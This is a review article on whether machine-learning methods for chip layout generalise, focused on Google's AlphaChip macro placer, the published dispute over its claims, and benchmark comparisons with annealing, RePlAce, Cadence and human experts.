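# Do AI-driven chip design results generalise? Judging academic claims against industrial use

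## How chips are designed and where learned methods enter

Electronic design automation (EDA) is software that turns a description of a circuit into a layout that a factory can manufacture. Chips now hold billions of transistors, far more than anyone could draw by hand, and for decades EDA tools have produced the layouts with fixed algorithms. Over roughly the past ten years, researchers have added learned methods, which are trained on data or experience. Many papers report that a learned method does some part of the job better than engineers or commercial tools, and chip companies report using a few of these methods on real products.

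A method generalises if it keeps its reported advantage on designs, manufacturing technologies, sizes and tool versions that its developers did not use. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a workshop on AI for chip design in December 2024. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) lists generalisation first among the "showstoppers" for AI in chip layout, because models often fail to adapt to designs or technologies unlike their training data. The workshop was not a gathering of sceptics, as its speakers included Jeff Dean of Google and Igor Markov, who have argued on opposite sides about Google's own layout method. However, the report is based on expert discussion, and measurements are needed to establish the size of the problem.

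### One block from code to layout

Ariane is an open-source processor core used in many layout studies. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, ran it through a complete commercial flow and published the scripts. The figures for Ariane below come from the late-2025 revision of that study unless otherwise noted.

Engineers first write the block in register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually Verilog. The code defines which values the circuit stores and how it computes the next ones at each tick of the clock. Engineers then verify the code by simulation and mathematical proof. Chen and colleagues cite industry reports in which verification takes up to 80% of design effort, and Zang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, put it at over 60% of the design cycle. Both figures are rough, but either one limits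 how much of a whole project a faster layout tool can save.

Logic synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and their connections. As *AutoEDA* (2025) describes it, the tool rewrites the code as a graph of elementary logic operations, reshapes the graph to shorten its longest chains, and builds the result from standard cells, the small logic gates in a manufacturer's library. Ariane's netlist has between 99,000 and 117,000 standard cells, depending on the library. About 20,000 of them are flip-flops, which hold one bit from one clock tick to the next. The netlist also contains 133 macros, large pre-designed blocks that here are identical memories.

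The choice of library ties the netlist to a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as 45 nm or 7 nm. Each node has a process design kit (PDK), the rules and models a designer needs to use it. Manufacturers keep their PDKs confidential, so academics rely on open substitutes. Cheng and colleagues used NanGate45 for 45 nm and ASAP7, a kit from Arizona State University and Arm, for 7 nm.

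Floorplanning fixes the outline of the block, the positions of its pins and the regions for its large parts. Ariane's components fill 68% of its outline. Macro placement, the next step, sets the positions of its 133 memories. Cadence's commercial placer took about three minutes to do this at 45 nm, and human experts took under 12 hours for each design in the study. A grid of power wires follows, and then the software places the roughly 100,000 standard cells, keeping connected cells close together while leaving room for the wires between them.

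Clock tree synthesis builds the network of wires and buffers that carries the clock signal to every flip-flop. The signal should reach them all at nearly the same moment, and the spread in arrival times is called skew. Routing then draws the remaining connections on the chip's metal layers, subject to design rules such as the minimum spacing between wires. After a last round of optimisation, the layout must pass a set of final checks, called signoff, before tape-out, its release to the factory.

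Routing is the slow stage, taking up to 70% of total design time according to *VeriHGN* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Runtime also rises steeply with design size. *GOALPlace* (2024) reports 70 to 100 minutes for Ariane at 7 nm, and 24 to 33 hours for MemPool Group, a many-core block with 2.7 million cells. *VeriHGN* reports days to weeks for one pass over a design with millions of cells, and teams usually need several passes.

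Each stage works within limits set by the earlier ones, so a problem found late can force a lot of rework. The floorplan constrains placement, and according to *OpenLayout* (2026), placement determines how much congestion and timing margin the clock tree and the router have to work with. For example, if two rows of Ariane's memories leave too narrow a channel between them, the problem won't appear in the netlist, and cell placement may finish without errors. The router then runs out of tracks, and designers have to move the memories and repeat every later stage.

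*PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026), which presents a macro placer built on a language model, gives an example of how saving time on placement can create more work later. A simple annealing search placed the macros in as little as 0.03 seconds but left between 27,609 and 80,223 design-rule violations on several designs. Errors are harder to fix after tape-out because engineers can no longer observe or control the chip's internal signals directly. Bugs are then hard to locate, and a repair can require new masks and another wait for the factory.

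### What the numbers on a finished layout mean

Engineers judge a layout by its power, performance and area (PPA). These are Ariane's values after routing, with a human expert's macro placement:

| | 45 nm (NanGate45) | 7 nm (ASAP7) |
|---|---|---|
| Target clock period | 1.3 ns | 0.9 ns |
| Standard-cell area | 249,034 µm² | 16,613 µm² |
| Total power | 832 mW | 508 mW |
| Worst negative slack (WNS) | −88 ps | −104 ps |
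| Total negative slack (TNS) | −46.8 ns | −81.8 ns |

The two slack rows measure performance. For each point $e$ where a signal path ends, the slack $s_e$ is the signal's required arrival time minus its actual arrival time, so a negative slack means the signal arrives late. WNS is the worst slack, $\min_e s_e$, and TNS is the sum of the negative slacks, $\sum_e \min(0, s_e)$.

At 45 nm the slowest path is 88 ps late, so the block would need a clock period of about 1.39 ns and would run at roughly 720 MHz, against a target of 769 MHz. Since no path misses by more than 88 ps, a total lateness of 46.8 ns means that at least 530 endpoints are late. WNS indicates how fast the chip can run, while TNS is closer to a measure of the remaining repair work.

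The same RTL takes one-fifteenth of the cell area at 7 nm that it takes at 45 nm, so absolute figures mean little unless the process node is given. A comparison also needs more than one metric, because a layout can be better on one and worse on another. On the 45 nm Ariane design, Cadence's placer used 13% less wire than the human expert, but its total negative slack (TNS) was about four times as large, which means worse timing.

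### Predictors, optimisers and generators

It helps to sort learned methods by what they output, because that decides how anyone finds out that the output is wrong.

Predictors estimate the result of a stage that has not run yet. VeriHGN takes a placed layout and estimates where routing will be congested. SwiftCTS (Khadka, Roxy and Ahmed, 2026) estimates the power, wirelength and skew of a clock tree. Running the real stage shows whether a prediction is wrong. Khadka and colleagues did this for their best settings, using the open-source layout flow OpenROAD. For a JPEG encoder absent from the training data, SwiftCTS had predicted 189.63 mW of power and the flow gave 188.80 mW.

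During placement, a false alarm wastes a little effort, and a missed hot spot shows up in routing hours or days later. At signoff, according to *Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra* (2026), a review of graph neural networks in EDA, a confident wrong answer does far more harm than an uncertain one, yet few papers report how uncertain their models are. The review also reports that many published models that supposedly predict timing or congestion before routing use inputs that exist only after routing, so they give no early warning even though their accuracy looks excellent.

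Optimisers search for a design decision, such as a placement, a sequence of synthesis steps or a group of tool settings. Design-rule checks will expose an illegal layout, but a legal, mediocre one is harder to spot. Most optimisers use a proxy cost, a quick estimate of layout quality, to guide the search, so a good score proves little. Someone still has to finish the design flow and compare the result with the existing tool's. Khadka and colleagues note that GAN-CTS, an earlier learned method for choosing clock-tree settings, failed on nearly 45% of one benchmark and sometimes recommended settings worse than the tool's defaults.

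Some optimisers labelled "AI" involve no training, so questions about training data do not apply to them. *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) counts simulated annealing, a randomised search method from 1983, among its AI-based placers. It also includes DREAMPlace, which uses deep-learning software to follow the gradient of a wirelength formula.

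Generators are language models that write RTL, tests or the scripts that drive EDA tools. A compiler rejects bad syntax almost at once. Simulation and formal proof are slower and test whether the code behaves as intended. Zang and colleagues note that even code that passes can be useless if the resulting circuit misses its timing. Generated tests deserve more suspicion than generated code, because a broken design usually fails some test, whereas a weak test lets a broken design pass. Chen and colleagues report that critical bugs already escape verification flows with a claimed coverage of 100%.

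### Five ways a result can fail to carry over

The workshop's phrase "new designs or nodes" covers changes to the design, the process node, the block size, the tool version, and the rest of the flow around the method. A method may still work after one of these changes but fail after another.

To see how SwiftCTS handles new designs, Khadka and colleagues trained it on three open-source circuits and tested it on a fourth, rotating through all four. The average error in clock power was 24.5%, ranging from 5.7% on an Ethernet controller to 54.4% on a hashing core. A correction factor from one real run of the clock stage on the new layout cut the average to 3.3%. When the factor came from a different placement of the same circuit, the error was still 13.6%. The correction is therefore specific to the layout, and a new floorplan can count as a new design even if the RTL is unchanged.

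Hu and colleagues tested their congestion predictor on a new node. They measured how well it ranks cells from least to most congested, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. On 14 nm layouts, it scored 0.513 after training at 14 nm and 0.224 after training at 28 nm. Some of that drop may come from the circuits rather than the node, since the two datasets hold eight and ten designs. Further training the 28 nm model on half of the 14 nm data raised its score to 0.490, but labelling that data requires the routing runs that the predictor is meant to avoid.

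Training can also fail on larger blocks. Circuit Training, Google's public code for its learned macro placer, trained successfully from scratch on a 7 nm Ariane with 133 macros. When Cheng and colleagues joined four copies into one block of 532 macros, training from scratch made no progress in three attempts. Starting from a model that Google had already trained on other blocks worked, but it took 189 hours of fine-tuning, compared with 55 for the single copy.

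The baseline that a new method has to beat changes with the tool version. Cheng and colleagues placed the macros of the 7 nm Ariane with three successive releases of Cadence's placer and evaluated all three layouts in the same way. TNS was −128.6, −196.8 and −146.1 ns, from oldest to newest. Simulated annealing scored −141.1 ns on the same block, worse than the oldest release but better than the two newer ones. Cheng and colleagues consider the three layouts very similar overall, so this is a mild case. Tool changes affect predictors more directly, because predictors learn the behaviour of one particular tool. Chen and colleagues call keeping up with toolchain changes a serious challenge.

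The surrounding flow is the easiest of the five to overlook. Circuit Training can take rough starting positions for the standard cells from a commercial synthesis tool. In their first study, Cheng and colleagues found that these positions shortened the routed wire by up to 10% on the 45 nm Ariane. In the revision, which used newer Google code, longer training and the 7 nm Ariane, the wire was 5% shorter without them. Too much changed between the two experiments to identify what reversed the result.

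The effect also occurs without a learned method. *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research* (2026) compares six combinations of commercial and open-source tools on one encryption circuit. Replacing commercial synthesis with the open-source Yosys, while keeping the same commercial tools for every later step, noticeably raised the circuit's power. Two papers can therefore report different power for the same circuit because of a difference in synthesis, which comes before placement.

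## The running example: Google's learned macro placement and the dispute over it

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) presented the Google method behind Circuit Training and reported that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts. Google has since used the method on several of its own chips. Researchers inside and outside the company have disputed the result almost from the start.

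### How the method places macros

The method starts from a netlist that a commercial tool has synthesised for a block with a fixed outline and fixed pins. Such a block can hold a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. Handling every cell separately would make training far too slow, so a partitioning program called hMETIS groups the cells into a few thousand clusters, keeping the connections between clusters as few as it can.

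The software then lays a grid over the block, with at most 128 rows and 128 columns and an average of about 30 of each. It sorts the macros from largest to smallest and places them one at a time, each centred on a grid cell.

A neural network called the policy, or agent, chooses the grid cell for each macro. The first part, a graph neural network, turns the netlist into lists of numbers describing each component and its connections. It computes each connection's numbers from the two components at its ends, and each component's numbers from the average of its connections. Repeating these steps spreads information through the netlist. The second part gives every grid cell a probability. A mask rules out cells where the macro would overlap another one or push the local density above 60%, and the software draws one of the remaining cells at random according to their probabilities.

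After the last macro, a force-directed method places the clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull linked components together, adds a repulsive force between components that overlap, and moves the clusters in small steps along the resulting forces. Only then does the software compute a score, called the reward:

$$R = -(\text{wirelength} + \lambda \cdot \text{congestion} + \gamma \cdot \text{density})$$

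The sum in brackets is the proxy cost. Mirhoseini and colleagues set both weights, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, to 0.01. The wirelength of one net (a group of pins that must be connected) is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around its pins. If that rectangle is 3 units wide and 4 high, the wirelength is 7, apart from small correction terms. Congestion is the average over the most crowded 10% of grid cells after a quick, crude routing of all the wires. Density measures how tightly the components are packed.

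The reward has no timing term. Mirhoseini and colleagues relied on wirelength because it is quick to compute and correlates with power and timing. The policy needs tens of thousands of scored layouts, and commercial tools can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one. At that rate, evaluating 10,000 layouts one after another would take about 82 years.

Training repeats this cycle and adjusts the policy so that choices leading to better scores become more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and it is hard here because the feedback is sparse. On Ariane, the policy makes 133 choices and receives one score.

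Google's team pre-trained the policy for 48 hours on 20 blocks from its tensor processing units (TPUs), the company's AI chips. For a new block, engineers can use the pre-trained policy unchanged, which takes less than a second, or fine-tune it on the block for up to six hours. The macros then snap to the power grid and stay there while a commercial tool places the standard cells. For the TPU that went to production, Google added a simulated annealing step after the policy, which reduced wire length by 1.07% on average. An outside company then built the clock tree and did the detailed routing.

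### What the 2021 paper claimed

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that in under six hours their method produces layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", including power, performance and chip area. They also claimed that a policy pre-trained on more blocks places unseen blocks better and faster.

The main evidence compares the learned method with human layouts on five TPU blocks that were not in the training set. The human layouts came from the previous TPU generation, and a design team had refined them over several months. The table gives the human value first and the learned method's second. Lower is better throughout, and the paper prints negative slack as a positive number.

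| Block | WNS (ps) | TNS (ns) | Power (W) | Wirelength (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 | 3.74 / 3.59 | 51.12 / 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170 | 3.56 / 3.13 | 62.92 / 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 | 1.42 / 1.38 | 20.74 / 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 | 2.17 / 2.21 | 29.16 / 28.50 |
| 5 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141.0 | 3.23 / 3.28 | 37.99 / 36.59 |

The learned method has better worst negative slack (WNS) than the human designers on all five blocks, but worse total negative slack on three. Mirhoseini and colleagues can still call the results comparable because they treat timing as a requirement to meet, not a quantity to minimise. They consider a layout unusable if its WNS is well above 150 ps or its congestion exceeds 1%, and both sets of layouts pass. The comparison then depends on area, power and wirelength. On Block 2, the learned layout uses 16% less area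 and 12% less power. On the other four blocks, these metrics differ by about 4% or less, and some of the differences favour the humans.

The comparison was also not fully controlled. Google's researchers ran their own method, but the TPU team supplied the figures for the human layouts and may have used a slightly different version of the evaluation software. Both sets of figures were taken before detailed routing.

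The same table includes RePlAce, an academic placer from UC San Diego that uses no learning. It ran in under an hour on one processor, but its layouts for three of the five blocks missed the timing or congestion limits. Simulated annealing also did worse than the learned method in the paper, though only on the proxy cost.

The six-hour figure covers fine-tuning but leaves out pre-training and the later stages of the flow. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) points out that Google researchers had shown their paper's blurred picture of a TPU block elsewhere, with the same total wirelength of 55.42 m but a runtime of 12 to 24 hours. Google's paper is also inconsistent about how long human engineers need, giving months in the abstract and several weeks in the caption to that picture.

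### What Google published and what it kept back

Mirhoseini and colleagues described the network and the reward, listed the training settings, and included Ariane as a public example. They did not release the 20 training blocks or the five test blocks, citing confidentiality. They reported only that each test block had up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. They also withheld some settings of the commercial tool and offered the code "upon reasonable request". Google held one patent on the method and had applied for another.

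Google released Circuit Training in January 2022, but it provided the force-directed placer and the proxy cost calculation only as compiled programs, which outsiders can run but not read. Cheng and colleagues also found that the code differs from the paper in places. In the paper, the link between two components weakens with the number of registers (storage elements) on the path between them, which carries some information about timing, but the code counts only direct connections.

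The paper also did not mention that Google's team had used starting positions from commercial synthesis to even out the sizes of the cell clusters. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, say that this was a minor preprocessing step, that the public code has documented it since June 2022, and that they found no loss of quality without it on a newer TPU block. To the critics, the published method had unreported help from commercial software.

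The two sides still disagree about whether the code is open. Goldie and colleagues write that every line of the reinforcement-learning code is public and that they supply "source code or binaries" for the rest. Cheng and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that neither the code nor the data was fully available. Both statements about the code fit the facts, because people can run the binaries but cannot inspect their source code. The data is not fully available, because Google has never released the TPU blocks.

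### The dispute from 2022 to 2026

The first critics were a second group at Google, who wrote a draft called "Stronger Baselines" with some outside co-authors in early 2022. The draft argued that a well-built annealer beat the learned method. Google refused to let them publish it. Goldie and colleagues say an independent committee inside the company found the experiments did not support the draft's conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which the learned method beat the draft's annealer.

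Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher behind the draft, in March 2022. He sued for wrongful termination, alleging fraud and scientific misconduct in the research. He also alleges that subordinates of Jeff Dean, a senior author of the *Nature* paper, chaired the committee. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. They quote a sworn statement by a Google investigator that Chatterjee had suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". The investigator worked for the defendant, and the statement does not cover what has come out since 2022. In 2023 a California judge found that the complaint plausibly alleged retaliation and let the case proceed, but did not decide whether the research was fraudulent.

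Meanwhile, a group at UC San Diego was rebuilding the parts of the method that Google had released only as binaries. In February 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues published open versions of those parts, along with results on new test designs, in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. Simulated annealing and human experts generally did better than Circuit Training. Goldie and Mirhoseini, who had left Google in August 2022, objected publicly in March.

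In *That Chip Has Sailed*, their full reply, Goldie and colleagues argue that the San Diego group never ran the published method, because it skipped pre-training, used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested on older process nodes. They add that even this weakened version beat RePlAce. On pre-training, the San Diego group replied that Google had released no pre-trained model at the time. Google's own instructions for Ariane also stated that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the original paper's.

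Both sides also cite the Google engineers who helped the San Diego group, but their accounts contradict each other. Markov writes that these engineers reviewed the study before publication and raised no objections. Goldie and colleagues write that the engineers raised concerns in writing and in several meetings, including concerns about computing power and the weights in the proxy cost. Neither article includes the correspondence.

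On 20 September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper warning readers that its performance claims were in question and that the editors were investigating. The journal also retracted the accompanying commentary by Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the San Diego group, who had changed his assessment after learning more about Google's methods.

The editors then put the paper through a second round of peer review, which ended in April 2024. Karl Ziemelis, the journal's chief physical sciences editor, wrote to Google's authors that an addendum was the best outcome because "there is little that actually needs correcting". The addendum appeared in September 2024, and *Nature* removed its warning. Goldie and colleagues regard this as complete vindication. The editors evidently saw no case for a retraction or a correction, which counts against the misconduct allegations. However, Ziemelis's words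 come from a private message quoted by Google's authors, and the journal did not publicly explain why it removed the warning. The decision to let the 2021 paper stand also does not show that its method beats today's tools.

The addendum described the use of starting positions and added results for one more TPU block, whose details Google kept confidential. On the same day, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* gave the method its current name and announced the release of a pre-trained model. That model had learned from 20 TPU blocks, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, though Google advised users to pre-train on their own blocks. Outsiders could now test pre-training but still could not check which blocks Google had used to train the model.

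In November 2024 Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, published the harshest critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024). He combined the "Stronger Baselines" draft with the San Diego study and ran no experiments of his own. He alleged irreproducible practices, cherry-picking, misreporting and probable leakage of test data into training. Within days, Goldie and colleagues denied all of this and said he offered no evidence.

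Markov argues that the 2021 training and test blocks may have been too similar, which would be a form of data leakage. He infers this from a later Google paper, which found that pre-training on varied TPU blocks saved time without improving quality, while pre-training on earlier versions of the same design improved quality. Nobody outside Google can check this, so readers can neither confirm the allegation nor rule it out.

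Markov treats the agreement between the Google draft and the San Diego study as confirmation, but it is weaker support than it looks. Goldie and colleagues say that he co-wrote the draft without disclosing it, and the San Diego group built its annealer from the draft's description. The San Diego study used its own code and designs, however, so it remains separate evidence. Markov's publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), has since attached an expression of concern to his article, and in 2026 it was still investigating the article's content and disclosures. ACM had also invited Google's authors in December 2024 to submit their reply for peer review.

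In late 2025, the San Diego group published its updated assessment in a peer-reviewed IEEE journal, largely to answer *That Chip Has Sailed*. Cheng and colleagues tested Google's released model and 7 nm designs, ran 256 data-collection processes, up from 26 in their earlier work, and trained for twice the recommended length. They reached the same overall conclusion as in 2023.

Google has not answered with a head-to-head comparison on public designs of similar difficulty. When Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results in 2024, they supplied none. Goldie and colleagues point to published results on Ariane and on a 2015 contest benchmark, but Markov notes that designs in such contest sets have only a few macros.

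### What each side has at stake

Google designs its own chips with the method, owns patents on it and has promoted it as a major achievement of its AI research. The paper's two lead authors, Goldie and Mirhoseini, have a more direct interest because they now run Ricursive, a start-up that applies AI to chip design, and the work's reputation matters to their business.

Kahng and Chung-Kuan Cheng, the first author of the San Diego studies, both helped to create RePlAce, one of the tools that the *Nature* paper reported beating. Kahng has also said that he peer-reviewed the paper. Google's authors had consulted him about setting up RePlAce before they published. He has had several roles in the dispute, although his initial commentary welcomed the paper and his group has released its scripts for others to rerun.

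Markov works at Synopsys, which sells layout software that competes with Google's free code, and Kahng supervised Markov's doctorate. Markov disclosed both connections in the April 2024 version of *The False Dawn*. Goldie and colleagues complain that the journal article left out his job at Synopsys. They also say he admitted on LinkedIn that he co-wrote the Google draft, then later deleted the post.

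These interests are a reason to prefer evidence that other people can rerun. The San Diego results meet that standard better than the TPU table does, regardless of who produced them.

### The technical objections

Leaving misconduct aside, the two sides disagree on these points:

- Critics say that the 2021 paper compared the learned method with weak versions of existing ones. Its annealer had a limited set of moves, and it ran RePlAce on clustered cells, which is not how that tool is meant to work. Google's authors say that clustering improved RePlAce's results.
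- Google's authors say that the San Diego group gave their method too little computing power and stopped its training early. Critics answer that the method already uses far more hardware than its rivals, and that its six-hour runtime leaves out pre-training.
- The proxy cost ignores timing. Critics doubt that a better score leads to a better finished layout, and suspect that the timing gains on five blocks are noise. Google's authors reply that weakly correlated proxies are normal in machine learning.
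- It is unclear whether pre-training improves the final layout or only produces it sooner.
- Google's authors consider 45 nm and 12 nm designs a poor test of a method built for 7 nm and below. Markov replies that wirelength comparisons are valid at any node.
- Critics expect the coarse grid and the one-at-a-time placement to cause trouble on crowded blocks, on blocks with macros of many sizes, and on very large blocks.
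- Google's missing data and compiled programs prevent a full rerun of the 2021 results. Goldie and colleagues make a similar complaint about the San Diego group, which they say did not share the netlists behind its main 2023 results.
- Google's authors cite the use of their layouts in successive TPUs as proof of quality. Markov suggests that a company may use its own method on less critical blocks even when better tools exist.

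## Comparing with strong existing methods at equal cost

A reported gain is the difference between two results, so a poor result for the existing method increases it just as a good result for the new one does. Much of the argument over Google's placer is about this, with each side accusing the other of testing against a weak alternative.

### How the choice of baseline changes the answer

In spring 2026 the chip-software start-up Partcl and the trading firm Hudson River Trading ran a public contest, the *macro place challenge 2026*. Teams placed the macros of 17 circuits from a 2004 benchmark set, and the organisers scored them by proxy cost, where lower is better. The organisers published two baselines, simulated annealing, which averaged 2.1251, and the academic placer RePlAce, which averaged 1.4578. Partcl's own entry scored 1.5338, which was 28% lower than annealing but 5% higher than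 RePlAce. A paper that reported only the comparison with annealing would be accurate but misleading, because it would leave out the stronger baseline.

Baselines also become outdated. In *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, naveenvenkat reports that the winning entry averaged 0.9507, 35% below RePlAce. A new method that beat RePlAce by 20% on these circuits would score about 1.17, well behind the winner. The rules require the winner's code to be open source. These are proxy scores on old circuits, but baselines for finished layouts become outdated too.

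The two sides have used three versions of RePlAce in their comparisons. Google's 2021 paper used a standalone version that its developers had retired in January 2021, five months before publication. The San Diego group's 2023 study used another standalone version, which, as Goldie and colleagues point out, failed to produce a layout for two of the six test cases. For the late-2025 revision, Cheng and colleagues switched to the August 2024 version inside OpenROAD. It finished all nine cases, and its layouts used less wire than fine-tuned AlphaChip's in six of them.

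A test of whether the 2021 paper beat the state of the art should use the best tools of that time, since Google could not have run 2024 software in 2020. Someone deciding what to adopt now needs a comparison with today's tools. Papers often report the first comparison, while readers assume it tells them what to adopt now.

Besides the right version, a baseline needs tuning and the same inputs as the new method. The simulated annealer that Google used as a baseline in 2021 could swap, shift and mirror macros, but could not move one to a distant spot or shuffle several at once. If one placer gets rough cell positions from a commercial synthesis tool and its rival gets none, those positions may explain the difference in results.

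Finally, a comparison should state the computing budget for both methods. Annealing and reinforcement learning keep improving the longer they run, so either can produce the better result if the other is stopped early enough. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* gives a sensible rule: for each test design, show better quality at equal runtime or a shorter runtime at equal quality. The comparison should also account for hardware, because runtime alone is not a fair measure when one method uses eight GPUs and another a single processor.

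### Simulated annealing and "go with the winners"

Simulated annealing is the natural rival for Google's method because it can search the same grid for the same proxy cost without any learning. The program starts from a complete layout, makes a small random change and recomputes the cost. If the cost falls, it keeps the change. If the cost rises by an amount $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability

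$$P = e^{-\Delta / T}$$

where $T$ is a number called the temperature. Accepting some bad changes lets the search escape from layouts that no single change can improve. The temperature drops steadily, so the program accepts fewer and fewer bad changes as the run goes on.

In the San Diego group's version, the temperature starts at 0.005 and ends at $10^{-8}$. On the 7 nm Ariane, where the final proxy cost is about 0.93, a change that raises the cost by 0.005 has a 37% chance of being accepted at the start. Halfway through, the temperature is about $7 \times 10^{-6}$ and the same change has practically no chance. Each iteration tries 20 changes per macro, so a run of 18,000 iterations on Ariane tries about 48 million changes.

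Cheng and colleagues describe how, in 2023, the group ran 320 of these searches in parallel for 12.5 hours and kept the best layout. The searches exchanged no information, so one that fell behind early kept using a processor for the rest of the run.

For the revision the group added a 1994 scheme called "go with the winners". It runs 80 searches, known as workers. Half start with the macros in a spiral around the edge of the block, and half with them packed up from the lower-left corner. At nine evenly spaced points in the run, the program ranks the workers by proxy cost and copies each of the eight best layouts to ten workers. The copies then diverge because each worker draws its own random numbers.

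The new annealer achieved a better proxy cost on two of the three 45 nm designs with a quarter of the processors. Proxy cost improved by 9% on average across the three, and by 26% at most. Wirelength and power improved on all three designs, but total negative slack (TNS) improved on only one. The group had presented its 2023 annealer as a strong baseline, yet a thirty-year-old idea still improved on it by this much.

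The moves and starting layouts come from the "Stronger Baselines" draft, and TILOS, the research institute that hosts the San Diego group's code, lists Markov as a co-author of the draft. However, the code is public, and the same random seed gives the same layout on different machines, so others can check the scores.

### Nine cases and seven placers

Cheng and colleagues used three designs, each at 45 nm, 12 nm and 7 nm. Ariane is the smallest. BlackParrot, a four-core processor, has 220 macros and up to 835,000 standard cells, and the many-core MemPool Group has 324 macros.

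Three of the seven placers are versions of AlphaChip: one trained from scratch, one fine-tuned from the model Google released in 2024, and one, used only for Ariane, fine-tuned from a model the group pre-trained itself. The other four are annealing, RePlAce, Cadence's commercial placer with default settings, and human experts from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and UC San Diego.

AlphaChip and annealing used the same clustered netlist, grid and proxy cost. RePlAce and the human experts received no starting positions. Every macro placement then went through the same Cadence flow, which discarded any existing cell positions, built the power grid, placed the cells, built the clock tree, routed the wires and ran a final round of optimisation.

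The table compares the other placers with AlphaChip fine-tuned from Google's model, which was usually the strongest of its three forms. Each entry gives routed wirelength and then TNS, both as multiples of AlphaChip's value. A number below 1 means the placer beat AlphaChip on that measure.

| Design and node | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 0.80 / 2.24 | 1.03 / 1.80 | 0.81 / 3.76 | 0.94 / 0.90 |
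| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 0.87 / 2.03 | 0.81 / 0.58 | 0.70 / 0.24 | 0.78 / 0.22 |
| MemPool Group, 45 nm | 1.02 / 0.18 | 1.01 / 0.23 | 0.91 / 0.03 | 0.96 / 0.37 |
| Ariane, 12 nm | 0.89 / 0.88 | 1.02 / 0.98 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 1.04 / 0.53 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 0.87 / 1.07 | 0.75 / 3.37 | 0.66 / 3.25 | 0.71 / 0.36 |
| MemPool Group, 12 nm | 1.02 / 0.73 | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.86 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 0.87 / 1.34 | 0.90 / 1.18 | 0.83 / 1.39 | 1.16 / 0.78 |
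| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 0.82 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.73 / 0.25 |
| MemPool Group, 7 nm | 0.99 / 1.50 | 0.96 / 1.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.90 / 0.31 |

Annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases and reached a lower proxy cost in six. Cheng and colleagues write that AlphaChip had the better TNS, a measure of timing, in six cases, but their table shows five. This difference of one case hardly matters, because the proxy cost does not include timing and TNS varies widely between repeated runs of the same program.

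AlphaChip's three wins on proxy cost all came on MemPool Group, the largest design. Annealing may get worse as blocks grow, or it may have had too little time. To finish every annealing run within 12 hours, the researchers cut the iterations from 18,000 on Ariane to 4,500 on MemPool Group, which left a quarter as many changes per macro. AlphaChip trained for 90 to 113 hours on the same design. A longer annealing run would show which explanation is right.

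Cadence's placer used 9% to 34% less wire than AlphaChip in all nine cases and had better total negative slack (TNS) in six. The human experts used less wire than AlphaChip in seven cases and had better TNS in all nine.

Annealing used less wire than RePlAce on every version of Ariane, but more on every version of BlackParrot and MemPool Group. A method compared with only one of these two baselines can therefore look better or worse depending on which designs are tested.

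The strongest rivals in these results were a commercial tool and people, which matters when judging newer learned placers. *Expertise Can Be Helpful for Reinforcement Learning-Based Macro Placement* (Gao et al., 2026) reports average improvements over the runner-up of 32.53% in TNS and 7.74% in worst negative slack on two sets of public benchmarks. Comparing with the runner-up is good practice because it rules out picking a weak rival to flatter the result. But the methods the paper lists as beaten are analytical placers, black-box optimisers and other reinforcement-learning methods, so a chip company considering the placer would still want to see it compared with the commercial tool it already uses.

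### What each result cost

Cheng and colleagues calculate the computing resources used for BlackParrot at 45 nm in CPU-hours, counting one GPU as 10 CPUs, as Google's 2021 paper does. AlphaChip used eight GPUs for training and 256 processes to collect layouts for it to learn from, and took 64.01 hours.

| Placer | Processors × hours | CPU-hours | Routed wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, fine-tuned | (8 × 10 + 256) × 64.01 | 21,507 | 33.2 m |
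| Annealing | 80 × 11.2 | 896 | 28.9 m |
| Cadence | 8 × 0.33 | 2.64 | 23.1 m |
| RePlAce | 1 × 0.31 | 0.31 | 26.9 m |

AlphaChip used 24 times as much computing as annealing and about 8,100 times as much as Cadence's placer, and its layout has the most wire of the four. Cadence's layout has 30% less wire than AlphaChip's but uses only 3% less power, so the difference in wire matters less than its size suggests. The difference in timing is larger, with total negative slack of −356 ns for Cadence and −1,487 ns for AlphaChip.

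The conversion from GPUs to CPUs is rough, but it hardly affects the comparison. Even with the GPUs left out, AlphaChip's total would be 256 × 64.01, or 16,387 CPU-hours, which is 18 times annealing's. How one counts the collecting machines matters more. The hardware assigned to the job had 576 CPU threads, and counting all of them would bring the total, GPUs included, to 41,991 CPU-hours.

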